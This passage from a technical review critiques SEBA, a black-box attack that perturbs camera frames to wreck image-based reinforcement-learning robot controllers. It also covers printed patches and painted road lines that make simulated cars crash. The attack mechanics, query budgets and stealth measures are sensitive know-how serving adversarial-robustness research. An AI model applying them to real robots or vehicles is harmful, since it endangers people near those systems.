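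The generator alters the next frame too, and the victim chooses an action for it. If the critic estimates the value of that combination as 40, the target for the original frame is 0.6 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.2. If the critic had predicted 45, its prediction was 4.8 too high, and the update lowers it.

The critic stays fixed in stage 2. When the same frame comes up again, the critic's gradient gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change would lower the predicted return. If reducing the value in the example would lower the return, the generator's weights shift so that it adds less than 5 next time, or subtracts. The discriminator's gradient may push the weights in the opposite direction.

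In deployment, the attacker keeps only the generator. Each camera frame passes through it once and goes on to the victim, with no need for rewards or extra victim queries. In principle, this is fast enough for an attacker on the camera cable, unlike SimBA, which makes 400 queries per frame. But training the generator requires a copy of the victim to query and an environment that supplies rewards. Huang and colleagues describe the attack as transferable across domains, meaning that the method also works on Atari after fresh training. The main text reports no test of a trained generator on a different victim.

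### Returns near zero

The table shows the returns under SEBA on the five-task test bed, the lowest return under any competing attack, and the results of two ablations, in which Huang and colleagues removed part of the method and retrained it.

| Task | SEBA | Best competing attack | Critic trained on clean images | No discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 1.6 ± 4.0 | 29 ± 11 (MAD) | 19 ± 9 | 3.2 ± 5.2 |
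| Walker Walk | 35.7 ± 6.7 | 69 ± 15 (SimBA) | 118 ± 28 | 22.6 ± 8.1 |
| Walker Run | 17.1 ± 4.7 | 33 ± 5 (SimBA) | 60 ± 11 | 22.4 ± 2.5 |
| Reacher Hard | 0.3 ± 0.9 | 2.7 ± 6.6 (SimBA) | 13 ± 9 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
| Hopper Stand | 1.25 ± 3.75 | 1.32 ± 3.97 (MAD) | 11 ± 13 | 3.1 ± 2.9 |
| FID | 62 | – | 61 | 97 |

SEBA removes at least 96 per cent of the return on every task. The cheetah, which ran at 8.6 m/s without an attack, averages less than 0.02 m/s under SEBA. On the cheetah task and the two walker tasks, SEBA's lead over the best competing attack is six to seven times its standard error, if the 10 seeds are treated as independent runs.

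SEBA, MAD and PGD have no clear lead over one another on Hopper Stand. PGD reduces the return to 1.85 ± 5.56, and all three attacks have standard deviations almost exactly three times their means. That is the largest ratio possible for ten non-negative returns (if the standard deviation divides by ten), and it occurs only when nine of them are zero. So the hopper apparently scored nothing on nine seeds under each attack, and the ranking depends on the remaining seed, with returns of about 12.5, 13.2 and 18.5 respectively. SEBA's result on Reacher Hard has the same pattern, with a return of 3 on one seed and zero on the others. SimBA's mean of 2.7 on that task is only about one standard error higher than SEBA's.

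Returns this low also make attacks harder to compare. Once a robot has collapsed, a stronger attack cannot lower its return further, so a smaller ε would show the differences between methods more clearly.

On Atari, SEBA reduced the Rainbow agents' scores from 34 to 10 in Freeway, from 21 to 3 in Pong and from 8,858 to 982 in Alien. These reductions were less complete than on the torque tasks. In Pong, for example, a victim that scores 3 still wins, because the score is its points minus the opponent's. PA-AD reduced scores further in all three games. SEBA's results may be weaker on Atari because a perturbation has to overcome a margin before it changes a discrete action, or because the training budget was half that used on the torque tasks.

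### Training the critic on altered frames

Training the critic on clean frames weakens the attack on every task. The victim's return rises from 36 to 118 on Walker Walk and from 17 to 60 on Walker Run. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the clean frames the critic is trained on in stage 1 and the altered frames it evaluates in stage 2.

The weakened version still removes between 87 and 99 per cent of the clean return, and it leaves a lower return than the white-box critic-based attack on four of the five tasks. Most of the damage therefore doesn't depend on the critic having seen perturbations.

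Removing the discriminator while keeping the same perturbation bound has no consistent effect on the return. The attack becomes stronger on Walker Walk and slightly weaker on Walker Run, and the other differences are small. FID rises from 62 to 97, so the discriminator mainly affects how the perturbation looks.

### What a lower FID says about visibility

SEBA has the lowest FID of the attacks compared, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that its perturbations are hard to see. FID compares whole sets of frames, without matching each altered frame to its clean original or accounting for frame order, so it can miss changes that a person would see. Shuffling the frames of an episode would give an FID of zero, yet anyone watching the video would notice at once. More realistically, a pattern that changes from frame to frame can be obvious as flicker without FID capturing it.

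The FID can also overstate how visible a change is. Brightening every frame by 8 levels would be hard for a person to see without the original alongside, but it may shift the features of all the frames the same way and so raise the FID. The FID's sensitivity to faint patterns on a rendered floor is uncertain, because its features are learned from photographs, which contain textures and noise that a simulator's smooth surfaces lack.

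The FID of 62 is also hard to interpret because the main text doesn't give the FID for random noise at 8/255 or between two separate sets of clean frames. The second comparison would show how much of the 62 comes from ordinary variation between episodes. Huang and colleagues describe the measure as a distance between clean and adversarial state distributions, which could mean either matched frames or frames from separate episodes. If the frames come from separate episodes, differences in pose may also raise the FID, for example when the clean frames show a running cheetah and the altered ones show it lying on its back. The FID would then partly measure the attack's success, and SEBA's low value would be more impressive than it looks.

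A program would probably detect the attack more easily than a human observer would. The simulator has no camera noise, so a program could look for small irregularities on surfaces that should be smooth. SEBA's generator trains against one detector, its discriminator, but success against a network that trains alongside it doesn't guarantee success against a new one. A direct test would freeze the generator, train a new classifier on clean and altered frames, and measure its accuracy on frames from new episodes. A test with human observers would show them short videos and ask which ones had been altered. The comparison in the main text relies on FID and example pictures.

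### Where the critic's gradient comes from

In SEBA, once the victim has chosen its torques, the reward and the next state depend only on the true state and those torques. Changing the perturbation therefore cannot change the return if the torques stay the same.

The calculus makes the difficulty clear. Adding δ to the frame changes the critic's prediction Q(s + δ, π(s + δ)) through both of its inputs, and the total gradient is

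∂Q/∂s′ + Jᵀ ∂Q/∂a,

where J contains the derivative of each torque with respect to each pixel. All the real damage comes through the term with J, because the attack works by changing the torques. But J belongs to the victim, and a black-box attacker receives the torques as plain numbers with no derivatives attached. This leaves only ∂Q/∂s′, the slope at a fixed action. In a critic that knew the true state and predicted perfectly, that slope would be zero for every permitted perturbation.

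The shadow critic is not such a critic. It receives only altered frames, and its training data may not separate the image's effect from the action's. For example, a victim might always be in the same situation and set its torque to a = 2s′, where s′ is the altered brightness of one pixel. If the reward is 1 − a and later rewards don't count, every recorded example satisfies both reward = 1 − a and reward = 1 − 2s′, so all the critics in the table fit the data perfectly.

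| Critic | Slope in s′ at a fixed action | What a generator that lowers Q does |
|---|---|---|
| Q = 1 − a | 0 | Gets no guidance |
| Q = 1 − 2s′ | −2 | Brightens the pixel, which lowers the reward |
| Q = 1 − 2a + 2s′ | 2 | Darkens the pixel, which raises the reward |

The critic 1 − 2s′ ignores the action and attributes the action's whole effect to the image. It in effect contains a copy of the victim, and its slope is what the attacker needs. Huang and colleagues describe the shadow critic as a differentiable surrogate for the victim policy, which fits this explanation. To learn such a slope from real frames, the critic must be trained on similar frames with different perturbations. SEBA can provide some of this variety because the generator changes from one round to the next.

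The critic's loss doesn't favour 1 − 2s′ over the other two, so which one the critic learns depends on the network's design and initial weights. If the victim sampled its actions instead of always outputting the mean, the data would contain different torques for the same image. The critic could then learn that only the torque matters. Its predictions would improve, but its slope at a fixed action would be less useful to the generator.

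The slope can also reflect the situation a frame shows. Frames of a falling cheetah precede low returns, so the critic's gradient pushes an image towards features the critic associates with falling. The victim may respond with torques that suit a fall but would be harmful mid-stride. This would explain why a critic trained on clean frames still supports a strong attack. However, the victim may instead respond with harmless actions, as can happen when an attacker lowers V(s′) against a PPO agent.

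The implementation may instead pass gradients through the victim. Standard deep-learning software does this when a program computes the action with the victim's network inside the generator's loss, unless the programmer blocks it. The generator would then receive the term with J, and SEBA would be white-box in training, although it would still need no queries in deployment. Huang and colleagues state that the attack has no access to the victim's gradients or parameters, and their results are consistent with this. But they don't specify in the main text whether the loss treats the action as a constant, and they leave implementation details to the code and supplement. Checking in the code whether the action is cut off from the victim's network before it enters the loss would settle the question, as would retraining SEBA with the victim in a separate process that returns only torques.

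The Atari results offer some evidence that the image gradient is useful by itself. A Rainbow agent picks the move with the highest value, and a tiny change in the image usually doesn't change that choice, so no gradient passes through the chosen move. SEBA still lowered the Alien score by 89 per cent, whereas OPTIMAL, with the same generator design and perturbation bound, lowered it by 16 per cent. However, gradients could still have reached the generator through the agent if the implementation used the agent's underlying values instead of the chosen move.

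A critic that takes the clean frame and the perturbation as separate inputs, and leaves out the victim's torques, would remove the ambiguity. It would fit the attacker's decision process that Zhang and colleagues defined, in which the altered observation is the attacker's action. Its gradient with respect to the perturbation would represent the effect of the attack, including the victim's response. The attacker could learn this critic from inputs and outputs alone, but would still need enough varied perturbations.

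The paper also contains a sign error here. The generator's loss includes +λQ, so reducing it lowers the predicted return, as intended. A later formula gives the gradient of that loss as −∇Q, and gradient descent using that formula would raise the predicted return. The low scores suggest that the code uses the sign in the loss and that the later formula is a misprint.

### Steering a single torque

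In the steering experiments, Huang and colleagues retrained the generator to bring one torque into its target interval. SEBA succeeded on 97 per cent of steps for Cheetah Run, 91 for Walker Walk, 96 for Walker Run, 93 for Reacher Hard and 99 for Hopper Stand. PGD succeeded on 37 to 77 per cent, even though it used the victim's gradients.

For this experiment, the generator's objective becomes

maximise Q(s + G(s), a), subject to aᵢ lying in the target interval.

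It now favours a high predicted return, so the robot is meant to perform as well as it can while the attacker controls one torque. The main text reports no returns for these runs, so it is unclear whether the robots kept moving.

The constraint applies to the victim's output, and Huang and colleagues do not explain how training enforces it. If the cheetah's fourth torque must lie between 0.3 and 0.5, an obvious penalty is (a₄ − 0.4)². But if the victim returns a₄ as a plain number, this penalty has no gradient with respect to the generator's weights. The shadow critic does not help, because it predicts return, and a torque inside the interval may have a higher or lower return than one outside it. Giving the critic a new reward for hitting the interval would bring back the earlier ambiguity in an extreme form, because the action alone determines whether the attack succeeds.

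An attacker could still enforce the constraint without the victim's parameters. The most practical way is probably to fit a second network to the recorded pairs of altered frames and torques, and use its gradients in place of J. The attacker could also estimate the gradient from queries, but full finite differences would take over 4 billion queries for 100,000 generator updates on one frame each. Either method would add a step that the published description of SEBA lacks. Gradients through the victim would also produce high success rates, so this experiment isn't clear evidence of black-box steering until it is known how the constraint was enforced.

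The success rates should also be compared with how often the victims hit their intervals without an attack, which Huang and colleagues do not report. The 10 per cent expected from uniformly random actions is a poor baseline because trained policies don't choose torques uniformly. For example, a reacher that has arrived at its target needs little torque to stay there, so its second torque may often lie between 0 and 0.2 without any attack. The gap between SEBA and PGD is still informative because both attacks were tested on the same victims and intervals.

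### The claim to be first

Huang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to study black-box attacks on image-based RL agents with continuous actions. Pan and colleagues' earlier attacks covered agents with image inputs and agents with continuous actions, but not agents with both. A survey from May 2026, *Safety in Embodied AI*, is broadly consistent with the claim. Its table of attacks on robot control includes black-box methods such as RAT and IMAP, which were tested on MuJoCo bodies. It labels them "MLP-S", which appears to mean a simple network that reads a state vector. The survey also lists LIBERO-Plus (2025) as a black-box attack on vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Whether it weakens the claim depends on whether such models count as RL agents.

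All the SEBA scores come from Huang and colleagues' own experiments. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also runs black-box attacks in the DeepMind Control Suite against D4PG, a relative of DDPG that predicts a distribution of returns. It computes the perturbations for these attacks on substitute policies, so they do not test whether a shadow critic can guide a generator without the victim's gradients.

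## What a larger or smaller sample budget changes

SEBA is meant to be a strong attack that needs few samples. Huang and colleagues report the sample requirements below for the black-box attacks in their comparison and for PA-AD, whose level of access is unclear.

| Attack | Victims | Environment steps in training | Victim queries in training | Victim queries per attacked step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
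| SEBA | Five torque tasks | 160,000 | 800,000 | 0 |
| PA-AD, OPTIMAL | Five torque tasks | 4 million | 4 million | 0 |
| SimBA | Five torque tasks | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Square | Five torque tasks | 0 | 0 | 202 |
| SEBA | Atari | 80,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| PA-AD, OPTIMAL | Atari | 2 million | 2 million | 0 |

On both test beds, SEBA uses 25 times fewer environment steps than PA-AD and OPTIMAL, but only 5 times fewer victim queries. OPTIMAL's two totals are equal because it queries the victim once per environment step. PA-AD's totals are also equal, even though the original actor of Sun and colleagues takes a gradient through the victim before the victim acts on the altered frame, which would require at least 8 million evaluations of the victim. The lower count is further evidence that the rebuilt PA-AD uses a generator in place of that actor.

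OPTIMAL's budget of four million steps is large for these tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues trained their DrQ agents for 500,000 steps, so an attacker with OPTIMAL's budget could train eight policies of its own. The attacker could use one of them as the substitute in a transfer attack. Training it would take three times as many environment steps as SEBA uses, but no queries to the victim. This would suit an attacker who can make few queries, provided that perturbations transfer between image-based torque policies.

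An attack can also use recorded data instead of the resources listed in the table. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker starts with recordings of the task performed safely, which need not come from the victim, and uses them to train a substitute policy and a model of the safety constraints. At each control step, the attacker uses these models to search for a perturbation and sends the victim only the final result. The attack needs no victim queries beyond the victim's normal operation, but it needs suitable recordings and enough computing power to finish each search before the next observation.

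### When training pays for itself

SimBA uses 400 queries at every attacked step, so SEBA's 800,000 training queries would pay for

800,000 / 400 = 2,000 steps of SimBA.

An attacker who plans to disturb the victim for more than 2,000 steps uses fewer victim queries with SEBA than with SimBA. That is two episodes if the victim reads a new image at each of an episode's 1,000 steps, or eight if it holds each action for four steps. PA-AD and OPTIMAL use fewer queries than SimBA only after 10,000 attacked steps. To make a robot fall once, perhaps by altering 100 frames, SimBA needs 40,000 queries, a twentieth of the number SEBA needs for training.

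The break-even point applies to each victim separately unless a trained generator also works on other victims. Disturbing ten policies for 1,000 steps each would take 4 million queries with SimBA, whereas training SEBA once for each policy would take 8 million.

The calculation also assumes that SimBA needs all 400 queries per step. If 100 did almost as much damage, the break-even point would move to 8,000 steps. Huang and colleagues report SimBA at only one setting, so it is unknown how many steps it takes before SEBA needs fewer total queries than SimBA for the same damage.

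This comparison leaves out environment steps, which may take more time than the queries. At 20 control steps a second, each robot step takes 50 milliseconds, enough time for 50 queries at 1,000 queries a second. SEBA's real steps would then take 8,000 seconds, and its other 640,000 victim queries, which come from the world model, would take another 640. In those 8,640 seconds, SimBA could attack 21,600 frames, nearly eleven times the break-even number based on queries alone. But SimBA would need 0.4 seconds for each frame, eight times the interval between frames on the moving robot, so it would need 8,000 queries a second to keep up.

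### Hours on a robot

The next table converts the training budgets to robot time, again at 20 steps a second. The last column assumes someone takes 30 seconds to return the robot to its starting position after every 1,000 steps.

| Training run | Environment steps | Time in motion | Time for resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEBA | 160,000 | 2.2 hours | 1.3 hours |
| SEBA without its world model | 800,000 | 11 hours | 6.7 hours |
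| PA-AD or OPTIMAL | 4 million | 56 hours | 33 hours |

SEBA's run would fit into an afternoon, while 4 million steps would take more than two weeks of six-hour days. The number of resets is probably underestimated for all three, since a simulated cheetah can lie on its back for the rest of the episode, whereas a person would stop a real robot when it fell. As the attack improves, the robot falls sooner and needs resetting more often. If the reported steps are the victim's decisions, each held for two or four control steps, the hours in motion double or quadruple.

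These figures are converted from simulator budgets. Huang and colleagues ran SEBA in simulation, where an attacker can run many copies of the environment at once and faster than real time.

### Four imagined steps for each real one

The world model accounts for the difference between SEBA's two totals. As in IRIS, its encoder converts each frame into tokens from a learned codebook of image features, and its Transformer makes predictions from the tokens of recent frames and the actions taken.

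The attacker can then continue from a real frame without the simulator. The generator alters the frame, the victim returns its torques, and the Transformer predicts what happens next. The decoded result becomes the frame for the following step. After four imagined steps, the attacker starts again from a real frame.

Each real step therefore yields five transitions for the critic and the generator to learn from, one real and four imagined, and each of the five takes one victim query. With H imagined steps per real one, N transitions require

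N / (H + 1) environment steps and N victim queries.

For N = 800,000 and H = 4, this gives 160,000 environment steps, which matches the reported total. Huang and colleagues use the factor 1/H, which would give 200,000 steps and a fourfold saving, but their own figures show a fivefold saving.

They also retrained SEBA without the world model, taking every transition from the real simulator.

| | With world model | Without world model |
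|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 1.6 ± 4.0 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |
| Walker Walk | 35.7 ± 6.7 | 36.0 ± 10.5 |
| Walker Run | 17.1 ± 4.7 | 28.0 ± 15.0 |
| Reacher Hard | 0.3 ± 0.9 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Hopper Stand | 1.25 ± 3.75 | 0.35 ± 0.49 |
| FID | 62 | 64 |
| Environment steps | 160,000 | 800,000 |
| Victim queries | 800,000 | 800,000 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that removing the world model leaves the attack about as strong or slightly stronger. Walker Run is an exception, where the victim's return under attack is 28 without the world model and 17 with it, a gap of about two standard errors. No victim keeps more than 4 per cent of its clean return with or without the world model, so the comparison could show only a small difference.

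The ablation shows that 640,000 imagined steps can replace 640,000 real ones, but it doesn't establish that the attack needs either. It lacks a run with 160,000 environment steps and no imagined ones, which would use 160,000 victim queries, a fifth of the present number. If the attack were still as strong in that run, the world model would save no environment steps and would waste 640,000 victim queries. If the attack were much weaker, the imagined steps would justify the extra queries.

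Whether the exchange is worthwhile also depends on the attacker's access to the victim. Four fifths of SEBA's 800,000 victim queries use frames generated by its world model. An attacker with a private copy of the victim can run those 640,000 queries in about 11 minutes at 1,000 a second, instead of moving a robot for another 9 hours. An online service could answer them too, but its operator would see 800,000 requests with or without the world model. On a robot in the field, each query moves the robot, so the attacker cannot use generated frames.

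### How the totals arise

SEBA's reported totals don't obviously follow from its training schedule. Twenty rounds of two 5,000-step stages make 200,000 steps. If each were a real step accompanied by four imagined ones, training would use 200,000 environment steps and a million victim queries, both 25 per cent more than the reported 160,000 and 800,000. Sixteen rounds would match both totals, as would twenty rounds with 8,000 real steps each, but Huang and colleagues describe neither schedule. The Atari totals are exactly half as large, so they don't show which of the two possibilities is right.

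A "step" in the schedule may instead mean one network update. The schedule would then not show how many samples the attacker collects, and 800,000 queries would average four per update.

In that case, stage 2 could involve many queries that the reported total leaves out. Whenever the generator changes, it produces a new version of each altered frame, and the victim's action on that version is unknown. The attacker can keep the action recorded for the old version, which is out of date but needs no new query, or query the victim again. With batches of 64 frames, querying again in every update would take 5,000 × 64 × 20 = 6.4 million queries, eight times the reported total and more than PA-AD and OPTIMAL use. Keeping the old actions would fit the reported total much better. Stage 1 does not have this problem, because the generator is frozen and the victim's action on the next altered frame is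 already in the replay buffer.

The count may also omit the world model's own training data, since the attacker trains the model before the first round. If that training took 50,000 of the 160,000 environment steps and the attacker did not reuse those frames as starting points, the remaining 110,000 steps would yield 440,000 imagined ones, well short of the 640,000 implied by the totals. The exact ratio of one to five therefore suggests that the attacker either reuses the early data or leaves them out of the count. Omitting 100,000 steps would mean that the real total is 260,000 and the saving is threefold, while omitting 640,000 would mean that there is no saving.

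An attacker might spread the samples used to train a world model over several attacks. The physics doesn't depend on the victim, so one model could be used against many victims with the same body and task. With a log of every call to the simulator and to the victim, including those made before the first round, readers could determine how Huang and colleagues counted samples.

### Errors in imagined frames

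More imagined steps per real step would further reduce the number of environment steps needed. By the formula above, nine imagined steps per real step would reduce 800,000 environment steps to 80,000, and nineteen would reduce them to 40,000. The model's accuracy limits how far this can go, because each predicted frame is the input for the next prediction, so errors can accumulate.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule for how the error grows. Let e be the largest error in a single prediction, and suppose that a difference between two states grows by at most a factor L per step. The error is at most e after one step and Le + e after two. After H steps it is at most

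e(1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = e(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1).

For L = 1.1, four steps multiply the one-step error e by about 5, and twenty steps multiply it by about 57. For L = 1.5, the multipliers are about 8 and 6,650. If L is below 1, the error never exceeds e/(1 − L), however long the rollout is.

A robot that recovers from small pushes behaves like a system with L below 1. Near a fall, L is large because two almost identical poses can end with the robot standing in one case and on the floor in the other. The model is therefore least reliable near a fall, which is where an attacker wants to bring the victim and most needs the model.

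The effect on return can be milder, because a wrongly predicted pose lowers the return by at most 1 per step when rewards lie between 0 and 1. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), earlier work shows that the gap between predicted and real return grows at most linearly with the rollout length and the one-step error. The survey favours short rollouts that branch off from real states, as SEBA's do. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also lists cautious rollout lengths and regularly going back to observed data among the remedies for compounding errors.

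Short rollouts do not help if the model is wrong from the first step. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits, so the robot-training method it describes, World-VLA-Loop, feeds the updated policy's experience back into the world model. A perturbed victim is in effect a changed policy. If SEBA's world model learned mainly from a cheetah running normally, it has little basis for predicting how a cheetah slides on its back. Each rollout starts from real frames of the attacked victim, which keeps the imagined states close to the relevant ones, but these frames improve the model only if the attacker retrains it.

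An RL algorithm may also exploit such errors. *WoVR* (2026), which trains vision-language-action policies in a world model, describes how errors build up early in long imagined rollouts and lead to false signals of success. The policy then learns behavior that succeeds only in the model. WoVR starts its rollouts near the decisive moments of a task, which leaves fewer steps for errors to build up. An attacker could similarly learn perturbations that make the robot fall only in the model. SEBA is partly protected because one in five transitions comes from the real simulator and can correct the critic.

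Errors in the predicted reward matter less if they are random. According to *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026), reward noise with a mean of zero leaves the REINFORCE gradient correct on average, and the extra variance shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. SEBA trains a critic by least squares instead, but random reward errors average out there too, because least squares fits the mean of the targets. More imagined data would not correct a consistent error, however. If the model always gave a fallen cheetah a reward of 0.3, which is too high, the critic would fit that value more closely as the data grew and would still underestimate the harm of falling.

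SEBA's victim is fixed and was trained on the simulator's own frames, so it cannot adapt to the flaws in decoded frames as a policy trained in imagination can. If the encoder uses 16 tokens from a codebook of 512, it reduces 21,168 colour values to 144 bits, and the decoded frame may easily differ from the original by more than 8 levels in places. Well-chosen changes of that size make the victim's performance collapse, so the victim may also output different torques for a decoded frame. The attacker could measure this without any environment steps by querying the victim on real frames and their reconstructions. The generator also has to alter frames after decoding, because the encoder would probably remove a faint pattern.

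The ablation suggests that none of these errors did much damage over four steps. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), policies even kept improving as the imagined rollouts grew longer, throughout the range tested. The proposed explanation is that longer rollouts more often reach the end of a task, where the policy receives its only reward. SEBA has less to gain from longer rollouts, because the torque tasks can give a reward at every step and the critic already estimates the return after the fourth step.

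### Budget curves

Huang and colleagues report one training budget per method on each test bed. On the torque tasks, this is enough to show that SEBA outperforms OPTIMAL, since SEBA uses less of both resources and leaves the cheetah with a return of 1.6, compared with 272 under OPTIMAL. But one budget isn't enough to measure the size of the advantage. OPTIMAL may have stopped improving after 400,000 steps, in which case it didn't need the other 3.6 million and the factor of 25 overstates its requirements. Or it might need 100 million steps to match SEBA's result, or never match it. Sun and colleagues expect the latter kind of outcome, because they consider direct RL over image perturbations computationally intractable.

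On Atari, the ranking of the two attacks may depend on the budget. PA-AD reduces the Pong score to −21 with 2 million environment steps, and SEBA reduces it to 3 with 80,000. SEBA might reach −21 with more training, or PA-AD might already reach it after 80,000 steps. Pan and colleagues found that the victim's reward fell as they gave one frame-by-frame attack more queries, but there is no equivalent experiment for attackers that train on image-based torque policies.

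Part of SEBA's sample saving may come from reusing data rather than from the shadow critic's gradient. The original OPTIMAL trains with PPO, which uses each batch of experience for a few updates and then discards it, while SEBA's replay buffer lets it learn from the same transition many times. SAC also reuses data, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) runs both OPTIMAL and PA-AD with SAC as well as PPO, though on vector states. Training OPTIMAL with SAC on images for 160,000 environment steps would show how much of the 25-fold difference remains when both attackers can reuse data.

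An RL-trained attacker may fail to learn even with a large sample budget. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) trained attackers to steer a victim toward a goal of their choice by altering its actions instead of its observations. When the attackers saw both the victim's state and its actions, only one showed signs of learning within 5 million steps. Attackers that saw only the actions were significantly more effective.

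## Trials on driving simulators, robots and pretrained robot policies

Outside a benchmark, an attacker usually cannot edit the camera feed and has to change something the camera sees, such as a sheet of paper on a wall, the paint on a road or the light in a room. The attacker then designs one object instead of choosing 21,168 pixel values for every frame, and the victim sees that object from changing distances and angles. If the reward is unavailable, the attacker has to measure something visible, such as how far a car strays from its lane. In trials on a physical robot, someone also has to carry the robot back to its starting point after each failure.

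### A printed patch for a wheeled robot

Pan and colleagues name three further obstacles. Cameras add noise and shift colours, printers cannot reproduce every colour, and nobody can mount a patch at exactly the planned position and angle. Their attack prepares for these errors by simulating them. It pastes part of a perturbed image I′ into the clean view I through a random rectangular mask Kᵢ, then applies a random change Tⱼ of contrast, brightness or rotation. The attacker looks for the I′ that minimises

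Σᵢ Σⱼ CE(π(Tⱼ(I·(1 − Kᵢ) + I′·Kᵢ)), a′),

where a′ is the action that the attacker wants and CE is the cross-entropy.

Each extra mask or transformation adds queries to every evaluation of the loss. With ten masks and ten transformations, one evaluation takes 100 queries, so a gradient estimate that took about 3,500 queries on the simulated race track would take 350,000. The attacker can make all of these queries on digital images before printing the patch, and doesn't need any more to use it.

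The victim was an Anki Vector, a small toy robot. Pan and colleagues trained a DQN to drive it around a closed playground. The robot could go forward, turn left or turn right, and the reward was 3 for moving forward and −10 for a collision. They printed the perturbed image, mounted a piece of it at one of five positions in the robot's view, and tested 50 viewing angles between −60 and 60 degrees. The table gives the percentage success rates.

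| Attack | Front | Left | Right | Above | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 55 | 33 | 37 | 42 | 48 |
| Black-box | 50 | 29 | 31 | 33 | 38 |

The black-box patch does worse at every position, but only by 4 to 10 points. The results include odd percentages, which fifty single tries cannot produce, so the robot probably faced each angle more than once. The comparison does not include a blank or randomly coloured sheet, which might also change the robot's choice.

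The robot in this trial had three actions, so the trial is not evidence about continuous control. Success appears to mean that the robot picked the target action at a given viewpoint. If the robot output a steering angle instead, almost any sheet of paper would change the angle slightly, so a trial would have to measure the harm over a whole drive.

### Lines painted on a simulated road

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on roads in the driving simulator CARLA. The simulator comes with two trained driving models that turn a camera image into steering, acceleration and braking. One was trained to imitate human driving and also receives the car's speed and a command such as "turn right". The other was trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm A3C.

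The attacker runs the car past a pattern and records its steering angles and position, without using gradients or rewards. Each drive lasts 60 to 100 camera frames and takes 20 to 40 seconds to simulate. A pattern of one line has two parameters, position and rotation, and a grid search over them takes about 375 drives. A pattern of two independent lines has four parameters, and a search at the same resolution would take 12,960 drives.

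For the larger patterns, Boloor and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation. After 400 drives with random patterns, the method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the damage f(δ) from any pattern δ and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then tries the pattern with the highest expected improvement,

E[max(0, f(δ) − y_max)],

where y_max is the most damage so far. A pattern can score well because the model predicts heavy damage or because it is very unsure. The attack repeats this for another 600 drives, updating the model after each one.

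The 1,000 drives take 60,000 to 100,000 environment steps and the same number of victim queries, compared with 160,000 steps and 800,000 queries for SEBA. But the search sets only a few numbers to produce a pattern for one stretch of road, whereas SEBA trains a network that alters every frame.

Boloor and colleagues compared three measures of damage. The table gives the percentage of the 600 guided drives that stayed safe, so a lower percentage means a better search.

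| What the search maximises | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering to one side, summed over the drive | 18.2 | 99.0 | 72.2 |
| Distance from the normal path | 64.6 | 23.8 | 57.2 |
| Absolute change in steering | 0.2 | 22.7 | 0 |

Summed steering fails on the straight road because a swerve to the left and the car's correction to the right cancel out, even if the car crossed into the opposite lane in between. The absolute change in steering counts both movements. It resembles the objective of MAD, the strongest of the four rebuilt attackers on the torque tasks. When the absolute change guided the search, 95 per cent of the drives on right turns ended in a collision. These percentages describe patterns tried during the search, not repeated tests of a finished pattern.

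Controlling where the car goes is much harder than making it fail. Boloor and colleagues also looked for patterns that would make the imitation-trained driver take a different route through an intersection without committing an infraction. They made the car go straight instead of turning right in 26 per cent of attempts, but never made it turn left instead of going straight.

Most of this work concerns the driver trained by imitation, but the grid search also tested the one trained by reinforcement learning and succeeded more often against it. That result matters for Huang and colleagues' claim to have made the first black-box attack on image-based RL agents with continuous actions. Their review of earlier work also claims that they were the first to investigate any attack on visual RL in continuous control. The painted lines came six years earlier, but whether they are a counterexample depends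 on whether the A3C driver outputs a continuous steering angle or picks from a fixed list of settings. If the angle is continuous, both claims are too broad, though a narrower claim about small pixel changes on simulated MuJoCo bodies would still hold.

### More parameters, with and without gradients

The same laboratory later measured how much the lack of gradients weakens an attack. In *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) painted up to five coloured rectangles on the road to attack an imitation-trained driver that steers from camera images. They compared Bayesian optimisation with a white-box attack that follows the driver's gradients. The table gives the average infraction penalty over 40 driving scenarios. Crossing a lane marking adds 2 points, hitting a car or a fixed object adds 6, and hitting a pedestrian adds 9.

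| Pattern | Parameters | Bayesian optimisation | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One black rectangle | 4 | 3.85 | 4.25 |
| One coloured rectangle | 7 | 4.30 | 5.20 |
| Two | 14 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Three | 21 | 4.53 | 6.04 |
| Four | 28 | 3.79 | 6.35 |
| Five | 35 | 4.73 | 6.65 |

With one black rectangle, the two methods perform similarly. The gradient attack improves with more complicated patterns, but the black-box search hardly does, even though every pattern with fewer rectangles is still available to it. Thirty-five parameters are already too many for the search to optimize in 1,000 trials, and a camera frame has about 600 times as many.

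The gradient attack also needs far fewer simulated drives. It records three drives on the unpainted road and uses 58 calibration runs to estimate how a painted shape and its colours look in each frame. After these 61 runs, it draws the rectangles into the recorded video and improves them without the simulator. The whole procedure takes up to 2.5 hours, compared with 7 to 25 hours for Bayesian optimisation.

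Recorded video cannot show how the car will react to the painted pattern. Yang and colleagues therefore add random steering errors to two of the three recorded drives, to the left in one and to the right in the other, so that the pattern also has to work once the car has left its usual path. With five rectangles, this raises the average penalty from 4.17 to 6.65.

A black-box attacker could keep the recorded video and estimate the gradients by querying the victim. Finite differences over 35 parameters take 70 evaluations. If each evaluation covers three recordings of 80 frames, one gradient takes 16,800 queries, and 1,000 updates take about 17 million. Like SEBA with its world model, this attack would use fewer simulator steps but more victim queries. Yang and colleagues did not test this version.

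### Patches that transfer between robot models

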